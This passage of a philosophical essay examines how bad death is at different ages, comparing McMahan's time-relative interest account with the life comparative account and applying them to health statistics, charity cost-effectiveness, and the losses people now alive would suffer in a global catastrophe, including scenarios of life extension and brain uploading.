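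Spending is an imperfect guide to what people believe, because they may think that nobody could prevent most miscarriages. Bradley also suggests that a fetus might suffer an enormous harm that matters little morally, because the fetus has little or no moral status. Millum replies that people seem to think the harm itself isn't that great. The puzzle is how this could be true when the fetus has lost an entire life.

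### Parfit on what matters in survival

McMahan's answer starts from Parfit's claim about why people care about their own futures. Parfit thought most of us are mistaken in assuming that a person has a special, self-interested reason to worry about a future pain because the pain will be hers. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan calls Parfit's argument one of the great philosophical insights of the twentieth century.

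Parfit imagines a man whose body is fatally injured but whose brain is intact. His two identical brothers have healthy bodies but have lost their cerebral hemispheres, so a surgeon puts one of the man's hemispheres into each brother's body. People can survive with one hemisphere, so if the surgeon had moved only one and destroyed the other, we would say that the man had survived in his brother's body. But two people wake up after this operation, and he can't be both of them, since they are different people. Nor is there any reason to say that he is one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that the man no longer exists. Yet what has happened to him is unlike an ordinary death, because his relation to each of the two people contains almost everything he would want from survival. So identity can't be what gives him a reason to care about their futures.

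The reason must come from relations that normally accompany identity. Some are direct connections, as when a person remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief or character trait. Others are overlapping chains of such connections, which can link an old woman to her childhood even if she has forgotten it. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these relations come in degrees. If they are what matters, a person can have more reason to care about some parts of her future than others.

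McMahan disagrees with Parfit in two ways. He thinks the relations matter only if the same brain sustains them, so a perfect replica would not be a substitute for surviving. He also thinks that a little self-interested concern can remain when every psychological connection has gone. If someone were about to erase your memories, beliefs and character but leave you conscious, and then torture your body, you would still have reason to be afraid.

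*O dano da morte* (Dossena 2024), a study of objections to McMahan's view, retells a case that supports the general idea. You are twenty and have a painless disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would cure you, but it would also wipe out your memory and radically change your personality and values. You would then live happily for about sixty more years. If identity were what mattered, you should obviously take the treatment. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be wise, and many to be deeply opposed.

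Luciano Cunha gives an example that supports the opposite conclusion. A woman learns that in a year Alzheimer's disease will have destroyed all her connections to her present self. She must also go through a painful illness, either now or after the dementia, and it will hurt far more if she waits. Cunha thinks she should obviously choose the lesser pain, even though the later sufferer would have almost no psychological connection to her. Dossena replies that she will have a strong interest in avoiding that later pain whatever she decides now, so she can reasonably take it into account. McMahan mentions in *It Might Have Been!* that concern about future suffering may depend less on these relations than concern about future goods does. That fits both examples and barely weakens his view of death, since the future that most deaths take away is good.

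### Future goods and their weights

McMahan measures how great a misfortune a death is by the strength of the interest it frustrates. To find this, we take the good or bad that each future year would have contained and multiply it by a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person, at the time she dies, would have been related to herself in that year. Then we add up the results:

*strength of her interest in living on = (weight × good) in year 1 + (weight × good) in year 2 + …*

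If every weight is 1, this is the life comparative account again.

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggests some deliberately crude weights for a newborn: 1 until she is three, one half until she is fifteen, and 0 after that. The equally crude weights for the two adults below are based on full connection for thirty years and somewhat less after that, because the relations normally weaken over time. All three people would have lived to 90, at 8 points a year.

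| | Newborn | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Loss on the life comparative account | 720 | 560 | 80 |
| Weights | 1 for 3 years, ½ for 12, 0 for 75 | 1 for 30 years, ¾ for 40 | 1 for 10 years |
| Loss on the time-relative interest account | 24 + 48 + 0 = 72 | 240 + 240 = 480 | 80 |

The newborn loses the most years, but most of them hardly count, because she would have been only weakly related to the person who lived them. McMahan says it is almost as if that future belonged to someone else. With these weights, her death is a slightly smaller misfortune than the 80-year-old's, and both are far smaller than the 20-year-old's.

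The worst age to die must be somewhere between birth and old age, but where depends on how quickly children become connected to their futures. A five-year-old who would have lived to 90 loses 85 years, worth 680 points. Her death is worse than the 20-year-old's if her average weight is more than about 0.71, since 0.71 × 680 is roughly 480, the 20-year-old's loss. With each year she lives at that age, the years ahead of her fall by a little over 1%, so the loss keeps growing as long as her average weight rises by a larger percentage.

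McMahan is unsure where the peak is, or whether it is a plateau, and says it may come before adolescence. Millum puts the important change much earlier. A typical five-year-old understands past and future, has lasting memories and close friends, and may fear death. Millum thinks it would be elitist to require more sophisticated projects than hers before her future counts fully. If he is right, the two accounts disagree mainly about fetuses, babies and toddlers, at least among people whose minds develop normally.

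### Interests at a time

McMahan presents the time-relative interest account as a version of the deprivation account, so he and Bradley disagree only about how to measure the loss. He thinks a death can also be bad because of how it affects the meaning of the life before it.

McMahan uses "interest" to mean a stake in something, whether or not the person cares about it. His view differs from Williams's, which requires actual desires. The depressed man who would have recovered may want nothing from his future, but his memories and character still connect him to it, so his death is a great misfortune. A newborn also has some stake in her future, even though she cannot want it.

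Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, describes two ways of reading the account and raises a problem for each. One of them concerns three possible lives. Each number stands for how well one period of a life goes, and a life with fewer numbers ends sooner:

- (1, −1, 4), with a total of 4
- (1, 1, 1), with a total of 3
- (1), with a total of 1

As whole lives, these are in order from best to worst. But suppose that during the first period, the person's interests in the second period have a weight of 1 and those in the third only 0.1. If her future would be (−1, 4), her interest in living on is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so it seems better for her to die after the first period. The shortest life then ranks above (1, −1, 4), which makes the ranking circular.

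McMahan answers that Broome conflates two kinds of claim. The claims that (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1), and that (1, 1, 1) is better than (1), are about how good lives are, while the claim that she would do better to die is about her interest at the end of the first period. Broome thinks an account of the badness of death should follow from an account of the goodness of lives. McMahan's account is instead about what it is rational to care about, for a person's sake, at a given time, so he calls a fetus's death a "lesser misfortune" and avoids calling it less bad.

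This removes the contradiction, but it leaves open what a doctor should do. McMahan himself describes a fetus that a doctor can save only with a treatment that will make it suffer for a few weeks. It will then have some neutral years, followed by many happy ones. The fetus has almost no present stake in that happiness, so its present interests seem to favour death. McMahan suspects that most people would think the doctor ought to treat it. If they are right, she can't consider only the interests her patient has now.

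### Earlier and later selves

Broome's other problem is about a person whose interests conflict over time. In McMahan's version, a woman at 95 will remember her thirties but not her last few years, so she is well connected to her 95-year-old self at 30 but not at 90. At 90 she will get a disease that will kill her painlessly unless she has a painful treatment, which would give her five more years. The account seems to imply that at 90 she should refuse the treatment, and that at 30 she should try to make sure she can't refuse it. Broome thinks it can't be right that a person ought at one time to stop herself from doing what she ought to do at another.

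McMahan doubts that the story is possible. If she remembers her thirties at 95, those memories must already be in her brain at 90, and they connect her at 90 to herself at 95. But he gives a similar case, in which an atheist knows he will become a Christian by 90 and an atheist again by 95. A change of faith may not weaken the connections much, however.

McMahan also thinks the conclusion is acceptable. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and to lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away and makes it revocable only with his wife's consent. Many readers do not find this irrational, though he is deliberately frustrating an interest he will have later. McMahan says the same of a woman who, while competent, signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia, even if she would be contented then. These examples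 show that it can be rational to frustrate an interest one will have later, but they leave open whether a doctor should follow the woman's directive or act on the interests she has once she is demented and contented.

Broome stated this problem more sharply in his earlier book, and Hilary Greaves has also asked whether present or later interests should count. In Thomas's version, Teddy is a newborn and Robert is 20, and a doctor can treat only one of them now. Whoever she treats will live to 60, and the other will die in twenty years. Robert has the stronger interest in being treated today. But in twenty years, Teddy will have forty years to lose and Robert only twenty. The doctor would then wish she had treated Teddy, even though she had learned nothing new.

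Millum's solution is to measure each death by the victim's interests at the time he would die, no matter when the doctor has to act. This implies that she should treat Teddy, which seems right, but Thomas shows that it can't be a general rule. If saving Teddy meant that his first year would be full of suffering, that would count against saving him, even though at 20 he would have no interest in avoiding a year that was over.

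Adding together a person's interests at every time doesn't work either. If you have a full stake both today and tomorrow in avoiding a three-hour headache tomorrow, adding the two would count the headache as six hours of pain. And if we count only the interests people actually come to have, almost any choice can be justified by the interests it produces. Suppose the doctor must save either Teddy or Robert from immediate death. If she saves Teddy, he will grow up to have strong interests that support her choice, but he will never have them if she saves Robert. Greaves and others have read McMahan as holding this view, but he says that he rejects it and that it cannot guide decisions about who will exist.

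Thomas's most awkward example assumes that a horse has no stake in anything more than a year ahead. A vet can save only one of two newborn horses, Tammy and Tommy, and either would live to 20. Their lives would be equally good except in the last year, which would be pleasant for Tammy and neutral for Tommy. Obviously the vet should save Tammy. But neither horse has any present stake in that year, so their present interests are equal.

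Thomas thinks we should address the difficulties with McMahan's account by starting with a theory of what we owe to people who may or may not come to exist, and then applying it to the weakly connected stages of a single life. On this approach, Tammy's last year is a little like the life of another horse. The difficulties then look much like those that any theory of population ethics already faces. That makes them count somewhat less against McMahan's account in particular, though they remain unsolved.

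### Injury before birth

If a fetus has almost no stake in its future, that explains why killing it does it little harm. But injuring it in a way that makes its later life worse would then seem equally harmless, and most people think causing such an injury would be seriously wrong.

McMahan used to reply that a fetus that dies never acquires further interests, so its death frustrates only the weak interest it has now. But an injured fetus may grow up to have strong interests that the injury frustrates for decades. The account can therefore condemn injuring a fetus even if it permits abortion.

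He now thinks this reply often fails. Suppose a pregnant woman ignores advice to take folic acid and has a daughter with spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Without the condition, the daughter would have had a better life, but with different friends, work, husband and children. As an adult, she cares about the people and pursuits she actually has. Most of them would have been missing from the better life, so she may have no reason to wish she had lived it. On balance, the mother did not frustrate the interests her daughter came to have.

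McMahan therefore compares injuring a fetus with choosing to bring a less fortunate person into existence. He imagines one woman who, for some minor benefit to herself, knowingly injures her fetus and lowers her child's lifetime welfare from 1,300 to 1,000. Another woman, for a similar benefit, picks an embryo that will have a lifetime welfare of 1,000 over another that would have had 1,300. If the injury would change the course of the child's life from the start, his account implies no significant moral difference between the two acts. He concedes that most people think the injury is worse, and infers that the second woman's choice must be more seriously wrong than we usually suppose.

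The life comparative account easily explains why the injury was harmful, because it deprived the child of 300 points. But the account also implies that killing the fetus would have harmed it far more. Neither account alone supports both the view that abortion does little harm to a fetus and the view that injuring a fetus does great harm.

### Campbell's circle

Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, argues that anyone who gives young adults priority over newborns must reject a more plausible claim. In the paper's example, Alex and Ben are newborns with fatal diseases, and a clinic must choose between three medicines. Any years they gain would be healthy.

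| | Medicine X | Medicine Y | Medicine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years Alex lives | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Years Ben lives | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, the clinic should choose Y, because Alex gets thirty good years and Ben loses nothing. If only Y and Z are available, it should choose Z under the priority for young adults, because it is worse for Alex to die at 30 than for Ben to die at birth. If only X and Z are available, it should choose X, because it is better to give one newborn eighty years than another seventy. So Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z.

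Someone with these preferences might pay a little to swap X for Y, a little more to swap Y for Z, and more again to get back to X. Campbell admits there may be ways to avoid being exploited like this. But the clinic still has a problem when all three medicines are available, because for each medicine there is another it ought to choose instead if only those two were available. He thinks the best solution is to drop the priority for young adults.

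McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* accepts the circle and argues that it is harmless. On his account, dying just after one begins to exist is very like never existing, so saving someone at that point is like creating a person, which he assumes we have some reason to do, but a weaker one. When the choice is between Y and Z, Alex will reach 30 whatever happens and will then have a strong interest in living to 70, so his forty extra years can matter more than Ben's eighty. When the choice is between X and Y, Alex may die at birth, so his years have only the weaker kind of value. The weight of a benefit therefore depends on which outcomes are being compared, and McMahan sees no reason to expect a consistent order.

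With all three medicines available, McMahan would choose Y because it benefits both boys. He thinks Alex could not reasonably complain about dying at 30, because if the clinic had ruled out Y for Alex's sake, it should have chosen X, and Alex would have died at birth.

This explains why the ranking changes, but it has the strange result that an option the clinic should never take can change which of the others is right. The clinic should choose Z over Y until X becomes available, and then switch to Y. It should not choose X when Y is available, because Y is better for Alex and just as good for Ben. Campbell seems to have shown that the account has a drawback as a rule for choosing between patients, even if it is correct about what each patient has at stake.

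### A gradual scale

Millum defends the broader view that death becomes worse as a child's mind develops, which he calls gradualism. This view doesn't depend on Parfit's ideas. Peter Singer reaches a similar view by counting preferences about the future, which babies lack, and Joel Feinberg's theory gives special importance to aims such as raising a family or writing a book. But Broome's and Campbell's objections apply to any version of gradualism, so a gradualist can't avoid them by changing the underlying theory.

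The time-relative interest account gives a good reason for a doctor to save a day-old baby who will then die of the same condition at about 35, even though letting him die now would prevent that later death, which would be the greater misfortune. McMahan argues that the baby's only interest, however weak, is in living, and that he will never have a later interest that an early death would have served better.

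Illness is a harder case for this account. Millum supposes that a healthy life lasts eighty years and that what a newborn loses by dying is discounted to a quarter, so her death counts as a loss of twenty healthy years. A disability that makes each year half as good would be a loss of forty over a lifetime. Disability then seems worse for her than death. Millum answers that when we are deciding whether one child will live, we must discount both losses. The disability then counts as a loss of ten years and death as a loss of twenty, so we should save her.

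Millum accepts the surprising result when there are two children. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, which could either save one newborn's life or cure another who would otherwise live a full life blind. If blindness makes each year half as good, curing it does twice as much good as saving the other child's life, because the blind child will live to bear the loss. Millum adds that the dying child is worse off, which may be reason enough to save her instead. His figure of a quarter is arbitrary, but any discount on a newborn's death implies that curing some disability does more good than saving a newborn's life. The choice of scale therefore matters for health statistics and charity rankings, which have to compare deaths with illnesses.

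The discount could matter for adults too, if they lived long enough. Thomas borrows David Lewis's example of Methuselah, who lives to 969 but whose memories and plans never reach more than 137 years in either direction. If someone kills him at 100, he loses 869 years on the life comparative account, but the equivalent of 137 at most on McMahan's. Anyone deciding how much risk to take now for the sake of a very long life would need to know which figure to use.

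## What people now alive would lose in a global catastrophe

The simplest way to measure what the victims of a catastrophe lose is to estimate each person's loss and add them up. Nobody suffers the total, just as nobody has a thousand headaches when a thousand people have one each. But anyone deciding which of two disasters to prevent needs a way to compare them, and public health researchers have added up losses this way for decades.

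### How health statistics count deaths

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much death and illness each disease causes around the world. For every death, its researchers count the years of life lost, which is how much longer someone of that age could expect to live. They then add the years people spend in poor health, weighted by how bad the illness is. The total is measured in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, measure much the same thing as a gain, so two years at half of full health come to one QALY.

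Millum points out in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death* that on both measures a death is bad only because of the healthy life the person misses. This is the life comparative account with health in place of well-being, and it implies that the worst time to die is just after birth.

The researchers also had to choose which future to compare each death with. They use a single table of life expectancies, based on the lowest death rates anywhere in the world. They therefore count a five-year-old who dies in Chad as losing as many years as one who dies in Japan, though the child in Chad would probably have died younger even if she had survived this illness. The figures are closer to what McMahan calls a person's overall loss than to the loss caused by one disease.

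The study has not always ranked deaths this way. According to *The elephant in the bednet*, by Plant, McGuire and Dupret, the versions from 1990 to 2010 treated 10 as the worst age to die. The next version counted an infant's death as worse than a ten-year-old's but did not count stillbirths at all, so a baby who died an hour after birth was counted as losing a whole life, and one who died an hour before birth as losing nothing. Anyone who counts every lost year in full has to draw a sharp line like this somewhere.

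The choice affects a very large number of deaths. Millum reports from the study's 2010 data that nearly 800,000 newborns a year died in their first week in sub-Saharan Africa. If each of them lost 80 years, the total loss was about 64 million life-years, or the equivalent of about 16 million if we discount each loss to a quarter, as Millum did in his example of the newborn and the disability.

Millum favours some discount of this kind, but he finds it very hard to say what it should be. It depends on when death starts to be bad for a child, when each lost year begins to count in full, and how the weight rises in between. Self-awareness matters in McMahan's theory, but children recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, show embarrassment at about two, and only at about three seem to understand that photographs of them come from different times. The theory leaves open which of these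 stages matters, and how much self-awareness counts compared with memory or the ability to feel pain. Millum concludes that nobody can yet say precisely how the discount should change with age. But officials who wait for a precise answer will meanwhile be using the standard measures, which give full weight to every year lost, even when a newborn dies.

### Bednets or therapy

In November 2022, Plant, McGuire and Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for the charities that do most for people's happiness, tested how much a donor's view of death should affect where she gives. They compared three charities that work in poor countries. The Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticide-treated bednets, which mainly save lives. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, and GiveDirectly hands out cash.

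Their unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a rise of one point for one year in a person's satisfaction with life, which she rates from 0 to 10. To value extra years of life in this unit, we also need a neutral point, the rating at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. On the life comparative account, the calculation is:

*value of preventing a death = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained*

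Plant and colleagues estimated that people who die of malaria are 20 years old on average, would otherwise have lived to 70, and would have rated their lives at 4.95. If the neutral point is 0, preventing one of these deaths is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs. The charity spends about $3,000 to prevent a death, so a donation of $1,000 buys about 83. Bednets also spare families grief and help children earn more as adults, which adds about 7 and brings the total to 90. On the same basis, $1,000 produced 77 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 8 through GiveDirectly.

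The victims' average age is 20, but children under five make up 58% of the deaths, at an average age of about 18 months, while the other victims are 46 on average. So the young children account for about four-fifths of the years lost. On the time-relative interest account, most of those years count for less. Plant and colleagues assumed that a child's connection to her future grows steadily until it is complete, at age 5 in one version and 25 in another. On the Epicurean view, the only benefit left is the 7 WELLBYs from less grief and higher incomes.

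The right-hand column of the table uses the institute's 2024 estimate for StrongMinds, which was much lower than the one from 2022.

| Account of death (neutral point 0) | WELLBYs per $1,000 spent on bednets | Compared with StrongMinds at 77 (2022) | Compared with StrongMinds at 40 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life comparative account | 90 | 1.2 times as good | 2.2 times as good |
| Time-relative interests, full connection at 5 | 56 | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |
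| Time-relative interests, full connection at 25 | 41 | 0.5 times | About equal |
| Epicurean view | 7 | 0.1 times | 0.2 times |

The neutral point can matter as much as the account of death. If it is 2 instead of 0, the life comparative figure for bednets falls from 90 to about 56, the same as under the time-relative interest account with full connection at five. If it is 5, people who rate their lives at 4.95 are very slightly worse off for being alive, so saving them does them no good. That is hard to believe, but there is little evidence about where the neutral point is. Respondents in a British survey of 75 people preferred death to life at a rating of about 2, and the neutral point was 0.56 in a survey of 70 poor people in Ghana and Kenya.

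The estimate for therapy has changed several times. In 2023 the Happier Lives Institute cut its figure for StrongMinds from an already revised 62 to 30, because it had found smaller benefits for the rest of the patient's household and now adjusted for journals' tendency to publish favourable results. It also added the Against Malaria Foundation to its top charities, estimating its effect at 7 to 90 WELLBYs depending on the donor's philosophical views. In November 2024 the institute raised StrongMinds to 40. The institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* (2025) keeps that figure but notes that it would rise to 90 if treatment fell to $20 per person. The institute plans to revisit bednets but hasn't published a matching revision, so the right-hand column compares a newer estimate with an older one.

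A donor using the 2022 figures could choose therapy on almost any view of death, but with therapy at 40, she first has to decide how bad an infant's death is and where the neutral point lies.

### What people will pay for safety

Governments often value lives in money instead. Suppose each of 100,000 workers would pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life for these workers. They estimate such values from surveys or from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. US agencies use values a little over $10 million.

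Willingness to pay for safety measures how much people want it, whatever their reasons, not what they would lose by dying. A poor man will usually pay less than a rich one to avoid the same risk because he has less to spend, but he may have just as many good years ahead. A woman of 80 may pay as much as she would have at 40, despite having fewer years left, because she has savings and little else to spend them on. Babies pay nothing, however many years they would lose. We also can't assume that someone who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, since she probably doesn't have $10 million.

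A calculation based on deprivation instead counts the wellbeing that people would lose by dying. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Giving to others* that each rescue at sea by Britain's lifeboat charity is worth 177 WELLBYs on average. British government guidelines value a WELLBY at £13,000, so each rescue is worth about £2.3 million and costs the charity about £900,000. The value would fall sharply if the people saved were all 85, because they would have fewer years to gain, whereas the value of a statistical life would fall only if people of 85 were willing to pay less for safety.

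The value of a statistical life is still useful for deciding how much a government should spend on its citizens' behalf. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use it to assess US spending on preventing extinction. They argue that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 330,000 of the country's 330 million people on average, at about $1.2 million each. US agencies are prepared to spend far more than that to save a life, so the measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if we ignore foreigners and future generations.

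The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. If spending could remove the risk completely, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year for ten to twenty years. It probably couldn't, so Jones lets its effectiveness vary in his model. Under a wide range of assumptions, he finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3%.

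Both results depend on guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has much evidence about that. They also depend on applying the price people put on very small risks to larger ones. That price comes from people who expect to live about eighty years, so it leaves out whatever they would pay for the chance of a much longer life.

### Eight billion people with forty years each

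To measure the loss directly, we can go back to counting years. There are about 8 billion people alive, and on average they can expect to live roughly another forty years. If a catastrophe killed all of them tomorrow, they would lose:

*8 billion people × 40 years = 320 billion life-years*

Malaria killed about 627,000 people in 2020. If each of them lost 50 years of life, the total loss was about 31 million life-years. If everyone now alive died, the loss would equal ten thousand years of malaria deaths at that rate, and a 1% chance of this would be as bad, in expectation, as a century of malaria.

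Bostrom (2003) did the same calculation for a population of about six billion in *Astronomical Waste*, an article about what is lost by delaying technological progress. He thought the loss of forty years of life per person would be a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cared only about such losses should therefore treat the risk of extinction as very important, but it need not outweigh everything else. Bostrom's comparison seems right if the chance of a catastrophe is around 1%, but a catastrophe likely to happen within a few years would be a far bigger problem than malaria.

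The disagreement over infants matters much less here than it did for bednets. About 650 million people are under five. If each would lose 70 years, they account for about 45 billion of the 320 billion life-years, so leaving them out would reduce the total by only a seventh. The time-relative interest account also discounts the distant years of older children and adults, but as long as lifespans stay about the same as now, the two versions of the deprivation account give broadly similar totals.

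On the Epicurean view, people now alive would lose nothing if everyone died at once and without warning. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, and nobody would be left to grieve. They can still see some value in bednets, which prevent grief among survivors.

The estimated loss depends more on the neutral point than on the victims' ages. If people would have rated their remaining years at 5.5 on average, universal death would deprive them of 1,760 billion WELLBYs with a neutral point of 0, but only 160 billion with a neutral point of 5. Counting life-years doesn't require a neutral point, but it assumes that every year is worth the same.

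### If ageing stopped

The figure of forty years is based on the assumption that the victims would otherwise have aged and died much as people do now. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen consider what follows if some of them might have lived far longer. Longtermism is the view that the expected effects of our present actions on the value of the world lie mainly in the far future. Its defenders usually appeal to the huge number of people who might live then. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that the same could be true of a single person's own good, because if she has some chance of living for an extremely long time, most of her expected well-being may lie more than a century away.

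Their simplest case is a treatment that stops or reverses ageing. People would still die in accidents and from some illnesses. In the United States in 2019, 0.13% of people aged 30 died before they were 31. If someone faced that risk every year for ever, her life expectancy would be:

*1 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 770 years*

She would have a 27% chance of living for another 1,000 years, but only about two chances in a million of living for another 10,000.

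Gustafsson and Kosonen then ask how likely the treatment has to be for the years after the next century to outweigh the years before. If it works for her, she can expect about 94 years of life in the next century and about 676 afterwards. If it doesn't, she can expect 50 more years, which is normal for an American of 30. Where *q* is the probability that it works for her, the later years outweigh the earlier ones if:

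*676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)*

This is true when *q* is more than about 8%. At 8%, she can expect about 54 years either way.

We can use the same assumptions to enlarge the sum for everyone alive, starting from forty remaining years instead of fifty.

| Chance that each person gets a treatment that works | Average years each would lose | Total loss for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 320 billion life-years |
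| 1% | 47 | 380 billion |
| 8% | 98 | 790 billion |
| 50% | 405 | 3,200 billion |

These totals are probably too high for any given chance that scientists find a treatment. The table uses the chance that a particular person benefits, and many people are unlikely to get a treatment in time because they are too old or too poor. Most people in the world also face a higher risk of death than 30-year-old Americans do. Gustafsson and Kosonen also leave out wars and global disasters, though they cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If that risk recurred every century and the catastrophe always killed everyone, the life expectancy of 770 years would fall to about 320.

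The extra years may also be worth less than the ones people have now. MacLean (2024) argues in *Longevity* that for most people who reach a reasonable age, living longer does not add to the value of their lives, even if they have good reason to want it. On that view, the extra centuries would add little to the loss.

If the extra years are good, however, even an 8% chance of having them more than doubles how much people would lose in a catastrophe. That chance also makes the disagreement over psychological connections important again, because someone who lives for 770 years may end up having little in common with the person she is today.

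### Uploads and copies

Gustafsson and Kosonen define strong prudential longtermism to require that a person can expect to live at least 10,000 times as many years after the next century as during it. Even with a treatment for ageing that was certain to work, the ratio would be only about seven. To reach 10,000, the person would have to reduce her yearly risk of death to about one in a million. Freezing her brain in the hope that doctors could later revive it wouldn't help enough either, because something could still destroy the brain after it was revived.

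They think uploading might be enough. To upload someone, engineers would scan her brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. Nobody knows whether such a simulation would be conscious, and it would be worth nothing to her if it were not. A conscious simulation could run for as long as people maintained the computer.

Whether that would be good for her depends on whether connectedness (Parfit's term for direct psychological links) or continuity (overlapping chains of those links) is what matters in survival. A simulation that ran for a million years would probably discard its early memories to make room for more useful ones. It would then have no direct connection to the person whose brain the engineers scanned, though an unbroken chain would still link them. The distant years are worth nothing to her now if only connectedness matters, but they may be worth something if continuity matters.

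Continuity may also weaken as the chain gets longer. Gustafsson and Kosonen find it natural to multiply the strengths of the links. Suppose each year's self keeps a proportion *w* of the psychology of the year before, and every year is equally good. Then the first year counts for *w*, the next for *w*², and so on, and even a simulation that ran for ever would be worth only:

*w + w² + w³ + … = w ÷ (1 − w) good years*

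If *w* is 99%, an endless life is worth 99 ordinary years, and about 63 of those come from the first century. The later years are worth more than the first century only if *w* is above about 99.3%, and 10,000 times as much only if *w* is at least 99.9999%. A simulation would have little reason to remember its past that thoroughly.

The same discount could undo the result about ageing. If someone kept 99% of her psychology each year and had a treatment that was certain to work, the first hundred years would still count for about twice as much as all the later years. So the large totals in the table depend on rejecting this discount, or on people changing very slowly.

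Gustafsson and Kosonen get round the discount by making copies. Once engineers have scanned a brain, they can run many simulations of it, and each simulation can have copies of its own. If the number of copies grows faster than the links fade, most of the value in the original person's future will lie far ahead. But this works only if two copies are better for her than one. Their argument for this compares three outcomes, in which each number is how many good years a copy lives:

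- **A:** one copy lives 4 years.
- **A+:** one copy lives 4 years and another lives 1 year.
- **B:** two copies live 3 years each.

A+ seems at least as good for her as A, since it contains everything in A plus an extra good year. B seems better than A+, because one copy loses a year and the other gains two. So B is better than A, which suggests that we should add up the good years of all the copies.

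One way to resist is to average over the copies, as if the split were a lottery over which one she will become. Then A is worth 4, A+ is worth 2.5 and B is worth 3. But it is odd to say that her future gets worse because a second copy of her has a short and happy life. A better reply is that she has what she wants from survival as long as one copy does well, and further copies add nothing. On that view, A+ is just as good as A, but B is worse than both because no copy in B lives for four years. Parfit's case of the man whose brain hemispheres go to his two brothers shows that dividing is not nearly as bad as dying, but not that it is twice as good as ordinary survival.

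Adding up the copies also implies that, for any number of copies with wonderful lives, some larger number with lives barely worth living would be better for her. Many people will reject this, but Gustafsson and Kosonen accept it. They are not certain of their view, and they don't claim that uploading is likely to work. They argue that the possible gain is so large that even a small chance that their view is right and uploading works dominates what some people now alive can expect from the future.

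An obvious reply is that none of this should change what anyone does. A person will find out within a normal lifetime whether she will live for centuries, and she can wait until then to plan for them. If she prepares now and the technology never arrives, she will have wasted part of her life. Giving money to research on ageing requires no special concern for the far future, because it aims to change what happens in the next few decades.

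This is a good reply about savings and careers. It is much weaker about death, because someone who dies before the treatment arrives, whether alone or in a catastrophe that kills everyone, cannot make up for it later. The possibility of a very long life is therefore a reason to avoid dying soon, even if it has little bearing on how people should live.

### Speed against safety

It may also give them a reason to hurry, because people who are old or ill now could die before a treatment for ageing arrives. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that someone who accepts their argument should be more willing than an ordinary longtermist to take existential risks with AI, because fast progress in AI makes life extension more likely to arrive in time.

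Bostrom had made much the same point in 2003. He asked what a utilitarian should do if she held a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because it makes past or present lives worse, not because it prevents future ones. If she thinks nobody now alive has any real chance of seeing an advanced civilisation spread through space, his answer was that each person would lose forty years of life.

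He thought such confidence was unreasonable because people have a poor record of predicting technology. He thought we should give at least a 1% chance to the breakthroughs that would let some people now alive survive that long. They might then live for billions of subjective years, with much greater mental powers. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth ten million years on average, compared with the forty that each person would otherwise lose.

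The result holds only if extra years and resources keep making people better off. Bostrom admits that they often don't today, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. He replies that future technology might turn resources into well-being, for instance by extending people's minds as well as their lives. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume without any experience of such a future.

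It also depends on letting a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh almost everything else. Many people find this fanatical, and would not give up an ordinary life for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer one, however long. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that people who depart from the standard theory of expected value can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. The worry is weaker for the treatment for ageing. The years after the next century outweigh the earlier ones only if the treatment has more than about an 8% chance of working, and that is not a tiny probability.

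If Bostrom's assumptions are right, a person-affecting utilitarian has a much stronger reason to prevent extinction than she would if each person stood to lose only forty years. But for her "it is crucial that extant people be saved", not only that humanity survives. Delaying a dangerous technology to make it safer may save everyone from a catastrophe, but some people will die of old age during the delay, so she has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against those deaths.

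## Human extinction and the people who would never be born

The life-years counted so far all belong to people alive now. But these eight billion people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them painfully and too early. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference is whether anyone outlives them. If extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, something that matters must be missing afterwards, and the obvious candidate is the people who would have been born.

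### Peace, 99% dead and 100% dead

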